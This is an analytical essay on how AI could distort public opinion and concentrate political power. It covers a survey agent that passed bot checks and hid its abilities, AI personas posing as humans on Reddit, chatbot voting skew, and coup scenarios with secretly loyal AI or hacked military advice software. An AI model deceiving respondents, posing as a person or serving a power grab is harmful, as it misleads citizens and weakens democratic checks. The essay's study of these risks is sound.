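Survey respondents in democracies have less to fear, but anyone with a language model can now invent respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes online surveys by itself. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words that assigned it an age, income, education and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers, paused as if reading, moved the mouse like a person, and made and corrected typing errors.

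Westwood gave the AI 20 standard questions for catching bots and careless people, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also hid abilities that would have exposed it as a machine, nearly always declining to recite the Constitution or write computer code.

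Adding a short instruction to the prompt made the agent partisan. Without one, 38 percent of its simulated people chose the Republican in the 2028 presidential race. That share rose to 97 percent when the agent was told to give answers favorable to Republicans, and fell to 1 percent when it was told to give answers favorable to Democrats. The simulated people still reported the party they had been assigned, so a pollster who weighted by party would not have noticed anything odd.

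A small number of fake answers can change who leads a poll in a close race. If a candidate leads by 1 point among 1,600 respondents, the lead is 16 people, and 17 extra answers for the opponent reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the leader in each of seven major national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. It would have taken 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

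Whether anyone could get the fakes into a good poll is much less clear. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the agent never had to join a real survey panel, build up a credible history there or get past checks that compare accounts and devices. The objection is sound, although two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised the survey company Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Westwood also acknowledges that attackers would need accounts and would have to be selected for the poll. He thinks surveys that anyone can join are most at risk, and that surveys that draw telephone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune.

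So far, there is little sign that chatbots are answering many online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, in which fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed to come from a machine. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16 percent of 400 responses. The suspicious answers were mostly of poor quality, which suggests they came from older kinds of bots, since the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly all measures. In a trial, Prolific's detector had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood replied that outsiders cannot verify this, because the company has not shared the detector.

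The trial also doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone determined to evade it. A rate of 1 percent is reassuring only if the fake answers are unrelated to each other. In a poll of 1,600 people, one person who controlled all 16 fake answers could erase a 1-point lead.

Fake respondents would do the most damage to the cheap online polls that newspapers, universities and small parties can afford. A government that calls named citizens and checks them against its own records would be much better protected. A ruler could therefore gain from flooding the public's polls with fake respondents even if nobody believed the results, because he would still have reliable polls of his own.

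### Fake letters and fake crowds

Politicians also judge opinion by their mail. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails about policy to roughly 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students', with a difference of about 2 percentage points. GPT-3 is an old model, so a current one would probably do at least as well.

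A reply doesn't prove that the email influenced anyone. But legislators could once learn from a letter, as they couldn't from a poll, that a voter cared enough to spend an evening writing it. If a program can produce a thousand different letters in that time, legislators have to find another sign of strong feeling, such as people turning up in person.

Fake people can mislead citizens as well. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, warns that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, adapt to each community and together fake a consensus. In Kuran's terms, these personas would change what people believe about one another. They could make a hated ruler look popular, or convince the third and fourth protesters that the second had already joined.

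The paper forecasts harm rather than measuring it, but single AI personas already pass as human. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counselor or a victim of sexual assault. The researchers reported that no user voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing. The forum's moderators objected strongly when they found out. Fooling people in one forum is still much easier than sustaining thousands of personas across a country. Those personas would also confuse any government that reads social media to learn what its citizens think.

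### Whether published approval changes support

Fake popularity is worth creating only if it affects people. Vladimir Putin's high ratings offer a good test, but researchers first need to know whether the ratings are real. In 2015 Timothy Frye and colleagues checked with a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing whether they support Putin. Some respondents see a list of three politicians and say how many they support, but not which ones. Others see the same three plus Putin. If the first group's average is 1.1 and the second's is 1.9, the difference of 0.8 means that about 80 percent support him. Frye and colleagues estimated his support at roughly 80 percent, within 10 points of the result from asking people directly. They later cautioned that list experiments can also make a leader look less popular than he is.

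Noah Buckley and colleagues then asked in *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) whether some of that support rests on Putin's reputation for being popular. In four surveys in Russia, they varied what respondents heard about his popularity and found that this significantly changed how many supported him. Respondents might have changed only what they felt safe saying, so the researchers combined the test with list experiments. The results indicated that actual support had changed.

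A high published rating can therefore help a ruler by both discouraging opponents and winning people over. A low one can do the opposite, which gives him a reason to publish good figures and withhold bad ones. Withholding figures is easier to hide when polls have no fixed dates. If a pollster publishes on the first of every month, people will notice a missing figure, as they would a cancelled election. Outsiders can exploit polls too. Westwood notes that the CIA has used them to manipulate foreign elections.

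### The case for publishing detailed forecasts

Rulers may benefit from private forecasts, but publishing forecasts might help voters too. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) argues that AI polls, which could predict votes in far more detail than ordinary polls, are potentially good for electoral democracy. It defends this view against objections about privacy, autonomy, tactical voting and manipulation.

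Detailed forecasts raise a privacy objection because they require someone to collect, store and publish detailed data about how people vote. Publishing results only for areas with thousands of voters would protect individuals from their neighbors, but not from whoever holds the underlying data. A vindictive government could also still use the forecasts to identify hostile villages and cut spending there.

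The autonomy objection is that polls keep people from forming their own judgments. The experiments on Putin's popularity give this some support, since participants changed their minds when they heard what others thought. But without published forecasts, voters would still hear claims about who is winning, mostly from the candidates. Knowing what other people want can also be a good reason to reconsider, for example if a voter had assumed that nobody shared her view.

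District-level detail helps voters most when they vote tactically, choosing someone other than their favorite because of a poll, though the practice has critics. For example, the ruling party might have 40 percent in a district, and two opposition parties 33 and 27. If the opposition parties are level nationally, a national poll doesn't show their supporters which one could win the district. A district forecast does, and if 8 of the 27 points move to the stronger party, it wins by 41 to 40. The ruling party may already know these numbers from its own research. However, an inaccurate forecast could send voters to the wrong party, and the AI simulation of the 2026 Senate races had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the candidates.

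Manipulation is the most serious objection, because a false forecast could exploit the same coordination. Someone who wanted to help the ruling party could publish figures that put the weaker opposition party ahead, or plant fake respondents to get the same result. Competing forecasters with published methods would make this harder, as long as they don't all depend on the same online panels. Voters can also compare each forecaster's final numbers with the count, but only after the election.

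## From influence to lasting power: the argument premise by premise

A false forecast can tip one election. The larger fear is that a leader or small group could use AI to gain power and then keep it, whatever people later come to want. That fear depends on five premises:

1. AI gives whoever uses it usable knowledge of public opinion.
2. AI can change how people vote, whether they act or what they put up with, by margins that matter.
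3. Some people have much better access to these tools than others.
4. Rivals, courts, parties and the press cannot offset the advantage.
5. Whoever has a temporary lead can turn it into lasting power.

All five premises have to hold for the same person or group at the same time. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, there would be a 17 percent chance that all five were true. But the last three tend to come true together, because a government that controls the broadcasters has better access to the public, weaker rivals and an easier time staying in office.

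At present, different organizations have different parts of what the argument requires. Andhra Pradesh has the records and the call center, OpenAI has a chatbot that people already use, and a big American campaign has the money to test its messages.

### Usable knowledge and margins that matter

Governments already act on what they learn from continuous measurement, which is the best evidence that the knowledge is usable. But frightened people give false answers and simulations miss sudden changes, so a ruler may be most misled when he is most in danger. Still, he only needs a better or earlier picture than his rivals, and even distorted figures can show a trend if the level of fear stays about the same. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for a government in a fairly free country than for a dictator.

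Whether AI persuasion can change who wins an election depends on how close the contest is. Karol Nawrocki won Poland's presidency in June 2025 by about 370,000 votes out of nearly 21 million, so about 185,000 people switching sides would have reversed the result. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots made Poles 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose the candidate the chatbot argued for. If a third of that effect lasted until election day, one conversation in 30 to 50 would win a vote, and reversing the result would take 6 to 9 million conversations.

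No campaign has come close to that number. A company whose chatbot millions of people open every day could reach it much more easily.

The experiments measured opinions, intended votes, petition signatures and donations, but not acquiescence, which means tolerating something one dislikes. This is a guess, but acquiescence may be easier to produce, since a person only has to stay at home.

### Governments

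Persuasive AI could give power to those who can pay for the best systems, such as large campaigns, corporations and states, and to the companies that supply those systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can decide which positions its model will argue for, so it would gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the model.

Incumbent governments know the most about individuals. They hold tax, health and benefit records, and people answer a call from them because it may be about a pension. They can also act on what they learn, for example by repairing a water main before a rival hears of the complaint. Many democracies forbid governing parties from using such records to campaign, so the advantage is greatest where nobody enforces the law.

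Incumbents can also advertise with public money. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026), the US government had spent $3.5 million by October on advertisements touting the Trump administration. Advertisers spent far more on Senate races, nearly $500 million in three weeks of September. Incumbents also get the blame when things go wrong, and they can lose office. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November.

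### Owners of chatbots

The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't have to find voters, because they come to the chatbot with questions. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. Far fewer people use a chatbot to decide how to vote. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) puts the share at nearly 5 percent of voters before the British local elections of May 2026.

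The owner's possible influence on an election is easy to estimate. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so in percentage points

change in margin = 2 × share of voters who ask the chatbot × percentage of them who switch

| Share of voters who ask | 1 in 100 switches | 3 in 100 switch | 5 in 100 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
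| 40 percent | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Nawrocki won Poland's presidential election by 1.8 points. In 2016, Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which decided the presidency, by less than 0.8 points each. A company that 20 percent of voters consulted could have reversed all three state results by winning over 3 in 100 of those voters, but the same shift would not have reversed the Polish result. This calculation assumes that the company favors one side and that nobody notices and compensates.

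There is no good evidence that a company has done this on purpose, but chatbots can be skewed without anyone intending it. During Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote five fictional voter profiles, one for each party with a national list, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for voting advice. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90 percent of tests with a detailed Tisza-aligned profile. It recognized supporters of the ruling party, Fidesz, much more consistently, though Fidesz still lost to Tisza. The researchers found no sign that anyone had engineered the skew. Tisza had risen quickly after 2024, so the training data may have contained little about it.

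A Dutch regulator found in 2025 that four chatbots steered voters to the same two parties in 56 percent of conversations, even though 15 were running. Erikson adds that a follow-up found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Accidental skew therefore seems to favor parties that people have already written a lot about. This often helps incumbents, but it also helps their biggest established rivals.

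The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots in October, before the November 2026 US elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the error could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated one time in three, those from Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and those from ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said the ordinary website gave comparable results.

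Errors like these can make people lose their votes, but they change who governs only if they hurt one side more than the other. Recommendations are more worrying. NPR's reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates to suit the voter's stated views. Such matching is useful, but anyone who controls it could skew it in close races.

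Journalists and researchers now test chatbots before every major election, so they would probably discover a crude tilt. A tilt that affected only certain users in a few districts would be harder to detect, because outsiders mostly test with invented voters.

### Owners of feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 on the two feeds that X, Elon Musk's social network, then offered. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

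Participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment and then switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favorably. They did not change party or come to dislike the other party more.

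Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram reassured many people because it found no political effect from the same switch, but it didn't test the effect of turning the algorithm on.

A feed can therefore have more lasting influence than a single conversation with a chatbot, because it changes whom people listen to afterwards. The evidence is limited, since the main comparison covers only about 1,200 people, who had all been using a feed that most users don't choose. It also doesn't show that Musk wanted this result. The experiment took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that the algorithm already favored right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought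 the company. But the experiment does show that whoever sets the algorithm can move opinion, on purpose or not. Musk also controls the chatbot Grok, so he has influence over both what many people read and the answers they get about it.

### Rich campaigns

Campaigns have less data than governments and less reach than technology companies, but they can buy advertising and testing. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of campaign spending on AI-made advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). By October 11, 2026, it had found $137 million spent on 220 of them. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that the total reached at least $187 million by the end of the campaign, and that more than 90 percent of it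 supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

If AI advertising were as powerful as some fear, such an imbalance should have been visible in the results. Republicans also outspent Democrats on Senate advertising overall, by $267 million to $196 million in the two weeks from September 28. They lost despite both advantages, but they might have lost by more without the advertisements, and nobody has compared similar voters who did and didn't see them.

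The count also probably leaves out the most convincing examples. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) relied on news coverage, AI disclaimers and images that looked artificial, so it would miss an ad that had no disclaimer and that nobody recognized as AI. The ads people recognized were often absurd, such as one showing a Michigan candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told NHPR that by 2028 voters will not be able to tell the difference.

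AI may even reduce the advantage of money by making ads cheaper to produce. An advertising producer said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000 to generate. This helps a poor campaign more than a rich one, but both still have to pay for airtime, which is where most of the money goes.

AI companies and their allies have also become political donors, partly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by July 2026 (WYSU, 2026). An AI company's owner who backed a candidate could therefore supply money as well as favorable answers from the company's AI, though there is no evidence that anyone has done both.

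The evidence for unequal access is strongest for owners of feeds and chatbots and for governments that ignore their own privacy laws. It is weakest for campaigns, because their opponents can mostly buy the same things.

### Whether rivals cancel each other out

If everyone has a persuasive chatbot, the effects may cancel. Hackenburg's team trained a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it persuaded people about as well as a large commercial one. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) also found that training made small models much more persuasive, though in environments built from records of past human persuasion rather than in a live campaign. A company therefore couldn't silence the opposition by refusing to let its model argue for them, because they could use an open model instead.

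*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) agrees that open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but describes three limits. A few companies still control the supply of advanced chips. Institutions tend to buy products that come with documentation and support, even when a free one would do. And someone still has to decide whose values an adapted model should reflect. These limits matter more to a government replacing its administrative software than to a campaign that needs a single chatbot.

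The more serious problem for the objection is that, even with equally good chatbots, the campaign that reaches more people has the advantage. Suppose two campaigns' chatbots each win 3 votes per 100 conversations. If one campaign holds 2 million conversations and the other 1 million, the first gains 60,000 votes and the second 30,000. The objection therefore holds for two well-funded campaigns, but not for a small party facing the owner of a national feed or a state broadcaster.

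Outsiders can at least influence what the big chatbots say. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, changed their answers about him by putting a page of questions and answers on his website. A BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post that named him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter, and within a day ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating parts of the story. Anyone can use this method, including liars, but only as long as the chatbot's owner allows it.

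News coverage helped correct some AI tools' errors in 2026. In October, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, which showed signs of coming from a Russian campaign. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, AFP tested the tools again and found them citing the fact-checks. The corrections worked because journalists were free to publish them and the companies wanted accurate answers. If a chatbot's owner wanted the false story to spread, journalists could expose the owner but couldn't change the chatbot's answers.

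Laws have done less so far. About 30 American states have rules on deepfakes in campaign advertising, but not all of them require a disclaimer, and only 27 percent of the AI advertisements in Wesleyan's October count carried one. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued more generally in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed and may not work when large numbers of AI systems act much faster. Courts usually rule months later, which is already slow for an election held on one day.

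The fourth premise is therefore doubtful in the United States today, where the party with most of the AI advertising lost. It is much more plausible in a country whose government already controls most of the press and the courts, but there AI adds to an advantage that the ruler gained by older means.

### Four ways to make a lead last

The best objection to the fifth premise is that persuasion fades. Most of the chatbots' effect on opinion had disappeared within ten months, and leaders who were popular when they took office have often lost that popularity two years later. A leader who wants lasting power therefore has to use a brief advantage to gain something that doesn't fade, such as a law, an appointment or command of the army. Four invented scenarios show how this might happen.

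**Winning close elections.** Suppose a governing party won 94 of 200 districts last time and lost 12 others by less than 2 points each. Its survey calls show that people in those 12 districts complain mostly about cuts to bus service. The party restores the service, tells residents it has done so, and uses a chatbot to remind its supporters to vote. If 1 voter in 100 switches to the party in those districts, it wins 106 seats and a majority. A small shift in votes has greatly increased its power, but only for one term, and the other parties will fight harder for those districts next time. This route is the hardest to object to, since a responsive government should restore bus service when residents want it.

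**Claiming a mandate to change the rules.** A president's polls show that 64 percent of people want faster trials. Her staff test 20 ways of presenting a constitutional amendment that speeds up trials and also lets her choose the judges of the highest court. She calls a vote for the week when support peaks, and wins with 54 percent. A year later only 42 percent would vote for it, but the judges have 12-year terms and repeal requires two-thirds of the legislature. The persuasion has to last for only a day, so the later loss of support doesn't reverse the change. Many constitutions make amendments slow for this reason, and the scenario fails if she needs a second vote a year later.

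**Keeping opponents divided.** Suppose three opposition parties are negotiating over a joint candidate. The ruler's surveys show that their voters agree about corruption but disagree about which language schools should use. For a month, he devotes his advertisements and friendly accounts almost entirely to the language question. Hardly anyone changes their mind about it, but supporters of each party stop trusting the other two, and the talks collapse. The ruler then wins with 40 percent of the vote, against 25, 20 and 15 percent for the three parties. This should be cheaper than the persuasion in Kunievsky's model because he doesn't have to bring anyone over to his side. The opposition can resist if its leaders see what he is doing and fear him more than they dislike each other.

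**Securing acquiescence in a seizure of power.** A president who has lost an election declares an emergency and refuses to leave. Most officers disapprove, but each waits to see what the others do. State television reports that 74 percent of people support the emergency, thousands of fake accounts post in support, and the officers' advisory software reports to every unit that the rest of the army has accepted it. By the time the officers learn that this is false, the president's allies hold the ministries and the television stations.

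In the last scenario, the president has to mislead only a few hundred people for a few hours. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and by 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can succeed if everyone else believes that resistance is hopeless. No experiment has tested whether AI could create that belief among officers, who can also check with each other by telephone. The risk would be greatest if the officers all relied on the same software.

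Changing the rules seems the most worrying route in a democracy, because it requires the least from the technology. The leader needs to gain only a few percentage points of support at the right moment, provided that changes to the constitution are harder to reverse than to make.

### Coups, wealth and persuasion

Persuasion is only a small part of the most detailed account of how AI could help someone seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names three main dangers. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties that no inspector detects. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than any human expert at planning, hacking, designing weapons and persuading.

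One of Forethought's scenarios is an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on his power. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. Messaging produced by these systems wins his party landslide victories. He uses AI to watch the population and to pursue opponents in court. To justify emergency rule, he stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without serious opposition. Persuasion helps him at the start and at the end, but in between he relies mainly on surveillance, selective prosecution and emergency powers.

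No experiment so far suggests that messaging could produce landslides. Forethought doesn't claim that current systems could do this, and assumes AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025. Persuasion has to achieve less in its military scenario, where officers hack the AI advice system that most of the armed forces use and make it tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support.

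80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems. Its profile of the problem describes three causes that reinforce each other. People might use AI to seize institutions, as in a coup. AI companies might become so rich that governments depend on them instead of on taxpayers. And most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organize against it, because of secrecy, the speed of change, biased AI advisers or deliberate manipulation. 80,000 Hours thinks this last cause would probably not be enough by itself.

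The profile also suggests that legislators could be targets, a possibility the voter experiments do not cover. A company could prepare a separate campaign for every member of Congress, with arguments to suit each one and offers of money and AI help for their reelection. Because a bill needs the votes of only a few hundred legislators, someone trying to change the rules might do better to start with them than with millions of citizens.

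There are good reasons to think power could stay dispersed. The limit on how persuasive anything can be may be quite low, several companies may stay about equally capable, and nearly everyone who now has power would lose it if a tiny group took over. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving at its December 2025 level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the coup report with two others, so the profile and the report should not count as independent support for each other.

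### If rulers no longer need public opinion

All five premises assume that a ruler needs people's support or at least their obedience. AI might end that need. Hume argued that even a sultan had to lead his guards by their opinion, but this would not apply to robot guards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments answer to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, since they need less from their people. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI in place of officials and soldiers would need even less from them.

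Elections might continue in such a country. In the future that Hadshar described to Qureshi, few people have jobs, and the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. Software from the big technology companies helps the parties choose candidates who suit those companies, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Voters are fairly content, but their opinions no longer affect the most important decisions. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, similarly warn of a concentration of wealth and power "preserving only the façade of democracy".

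If this view is right, studying polls and chatbots is partly irrelevant, because public opinion would lose its power however accurately anyone measured it. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on machines that can replace most officials and soldiers, and those do not exist yet. Until they do, somebody has to persuade legislators to pay for them, officers to accept them and the public not to object.

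Partial automation could make persuasion more useful before making it unnecessary. Suppose a ruler needs 60 of the army's 100 units to obey an illegal order. If all the units are human, he has to win over 60 percent of them. If 40 units are machines that obey only him, he needs 20 of the remaining 60, or a third, so persuasion that works on only a minority of officers could be enough. Once 60 units are machines, he no longer needs to persuade anyone.

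The effects of persuasion fade, but that would also offer less protection than it does now. A ruler who used a few years of popularity to replace soldiers with machines that obey him would not have to win anyone over again. Citizens who later changed their minds could no longer remove him by striking or refusing to serve.

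## Hungary from 2010 to 2026: a test of the argument

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years with human officials and soldiers, and for most of that time without AI. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. *The use and abuse of participatory governance by populist governments* (Batory and Svensson, 2019) describes how Fidesz then wrote a new constitution, curbed the constitutional court and put loyalists in charge of most supposedly independent agencies. Fidesz won three more elections, then lost in April 2026 by almost 15 points. Hungary is therefore evidence both for and against the fear that a government can manage opinion well enough to become very hard to remove.

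### Rule by reputation

In an informational autocracy, the ruler stays in power mainly by managing what citizens believe about him, and less by open repression. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that citizens come to believe "rationally but incorrectly" that such a ruler is competent and public-spirited, because they draw sensible conclusions from news he has filtered. A better-informed elite can see his failings, so he has to buy its members off or silence them. Mass violence would hurt him by spoiling his image as an able leader.

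Guriev and Treisman collected data on rulers of non-democracies who lasted at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than 10 political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. They list both Orbán's Hungary and Putin's Russia as informational autocracies, but concede that the boundary between informational autocracy and low-quality democracy is fuzzy. Hungary was much closer than Russia to that boundary. Hungarian opposition parties could campaign, and independent pollsters and news sites kept publishing.

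Fidesz managed the news mostly through ownership. *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) describes how the party concentrated media ownership among its allies. By 2026 pro-government outlets made up more than 80 percent of the traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), which six Hungarian civil society groups produced together.

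### The national consultations

In 2005, while in opposition, Orbán introduced the national consultation, a nationwide questionnaire that he said would help him understand voters' needs. After 2010 it became a tool of government. Social Europe's *Hungary's 'National Consultations' Are Not Referendums* explains that no law regulated it. The government wrote the questions, usually sent them out with a letter from Orbán that hinted at the answers it wanted, and announced the results itself.

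In 2017 the government sent every household a questionnaire stating that "Brussels wants to force Hungary to let in illegal immigrants". It then asked whether to detain such immigrants to keep Hungarians safe or let them move about freely. The government said that about 1.7 million of some 8 million questionnaires, or 21 percent, came back, and that an overwhelming majority of respondents agreed with it. Orbán then claimed that the Hungarian people had spoken.

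These surveys were almost useless for measuring opinion, because the questions were loaded and people chose whether to answer. But they put the government's case in every letterbox, including those of the millions who never replied, and gave Orbán a large number to quote.

It is less clear what happened to the respondents' data. Péter Magyar, the opposition leader who later defeated Orbán, called the consultations a data-collection exercise. Euronews' *Oposição húngara começa consulta popular com dez mil pessoas e chuva torrencial* (2025) reports that his party and Fidesz each accused the other of using surveys to build a voter database. The evidence about other government records is better. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that before the 2022 election the government used data it had collected from people applying for public services to spread Fidesz's campaign messages. Election observers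 found a similar practice in 2026.

### The 2022 election

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before Hungary voted on April 3, 2022. The opposition's joint candidate, Péter Márki-Zay, said in an interview that if NATO decided to support Ukraine with weapons, Hungary would of course go along. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Pragmatism at its peak* (2022), Fidesz's media then accused him of trying to drag Hungary into the war by sending soldiers as well as weapons.

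Hungary Today reported a late-March survey by a left-leaning foundation in which 61 percent of undecided voters and 30 percent of the opposition's own voters thought Márki-Zay would take the country to war. The opposition had little chance to reply on public television. One of its parties, Momentum, had appeared there once since 2018, for five minutes. Fidesz won 54 percent of the vote and 135 of 199 seats.

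The survey doesn't show how many votes the accusation won. Committed Fidesz supporters might have believed anything bad about the opposition, and would have voted for Fidesz anyway. But loyalty to Fidesz can't explain why almost a third of opposition voters believed the accusation too. The invasion itself also frightened people, and frightened voters may prefer a leader they know.

False beliefs also helped the government after the election. The EU's sanctions on Russia needed Hungary's consent, and Hungary had given it. Yet Political Capital's *Half of Fidesz voters believe government did not vote for sanctions* (2022) reports that in November half of Fidesz voters believed the government had not voted for the sanctions. More Hungarians blamed the sanctions for high gas prices than blamed Russia's cuts in supply, although the sanctions didn't cover gas. The government was running a national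 consultation against the sanctions at the time.

### Voks 2025

In 2024 Hungarians learned that their president, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse in a children's home. Magyar, until then a Fidesz insider, broke with the government that year and led a new party, Tisza, past Fidesz in the polls.

In March 2025 Orbán proposed consulting the public about Ukraine. Voks 2025 ("Vote 2025") had a single yes-or-no question, "Do you support Ukraine becoming a member of the European Union?" The campaign around it was not as neutral as this wording. Telex's *One-third of voters cast their votes in the government's advisory poll* (2025) describes billboards across the country, promotion during televised football matches, and messages to email addresses the state held for vaccine information. In one AI-generated video, Orbán used images of wounded Hungarian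 soldiers and of coffins filling a room.

Orbán announced the Voks result at an EU summit in Brussels on June 26. Of 2,284,732 votes, 2,168,431 (95 percent) were against Ukraine's accession. Hungary Today's *Referendum Outcome Revealed* (2025) reports that he claimed a strong mandate and said he would speak for more than two million Hungarians. The other 26 governments issued their conclusions on Ukraine without him. He could already block accession, since each step needs every member's agreement, so Voks gave him a justification but no new power. That justification spread abroad. In a later interview, according to Social Europe, a Deutsche Welle reporter asked an EU commissioner about Hungary's "referendum".

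About 29 percent of registered voters took part, if each vote came from a different person. Nobody outside the government could check whether each did, and Telex reports that people could vote online more than once by using different email addresses. But Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary Defends National Sovereignty as 2.2 Million Vote on Ukraine’s EU Accession* (2025) reports that only 244,564 votes came in online, so repeat voting online cannot explain much of the result.

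Self-selection could explain the entire 95 percent "no" result. Independent polls found the public divided on Ukraine's membership. Suppose Hungary's 7.8 million registered voters were evenly split. The result would still be 95 percent "no" if 56 percent of the opponents and 3 percent of the supporters took part. Tisza's survey that spring, the Voice of the Nation, suggests that many supporters stayed away from Voks. It drew 1.1 million people, of whom 58.2 percent, about 640,000, favored membership, while Voks recorded 116,301 yes votes.

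Tisza's survey was no better as a sample of the country. Telex's *Magyar* (2025) reports that 98.68 percent of the survey's respondents wanted to stay in the EU and NATO. But Tisza could still learn about its own supporters from the survey, since the question on Ukraine's membership got by far the lowest "yes" vote. In June Magyar said that Tisza did not support fast-track accession, and Telex thinks his statement was connected to that result.

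Orbán also presented Voks as a measure of his party's strength. He told a restricted audience that it was the only credible one, and that the polls showing Tisza ahead were untrue. When the pollster Medián gave Tisza a lead of 15 points, Fidesz posted that the Voks figures were real and the rest were fake. Ten months later Tisza won by 14.6 points. The 2.17 million "no" votes were a fair guide to Fidesz's support, since the party got 2.4 million votes in 2026, but more than six million people voted in that election.

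### The campaign and result of 2026

Fidesz entered the campaign with large advantages. Its majority had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 and abolished the limit on campaign spending in 2025. In autumn 2025 the government ran another consultation, which warned of tax rises that Tisza was supposedly planning. According to HVG's *Nyomozás indult Orbánék Tisza-adóval riogató nemzeti konzultációjának ügyében* (2026), the consultation cost 12 billion forints of public money. In March a court ruled that Tisza had nothing to do with the alleged plans. The police had refused to investigate the spending, saying the questions concerned government policy in general, but prosecutors ordered an investigation after the election.

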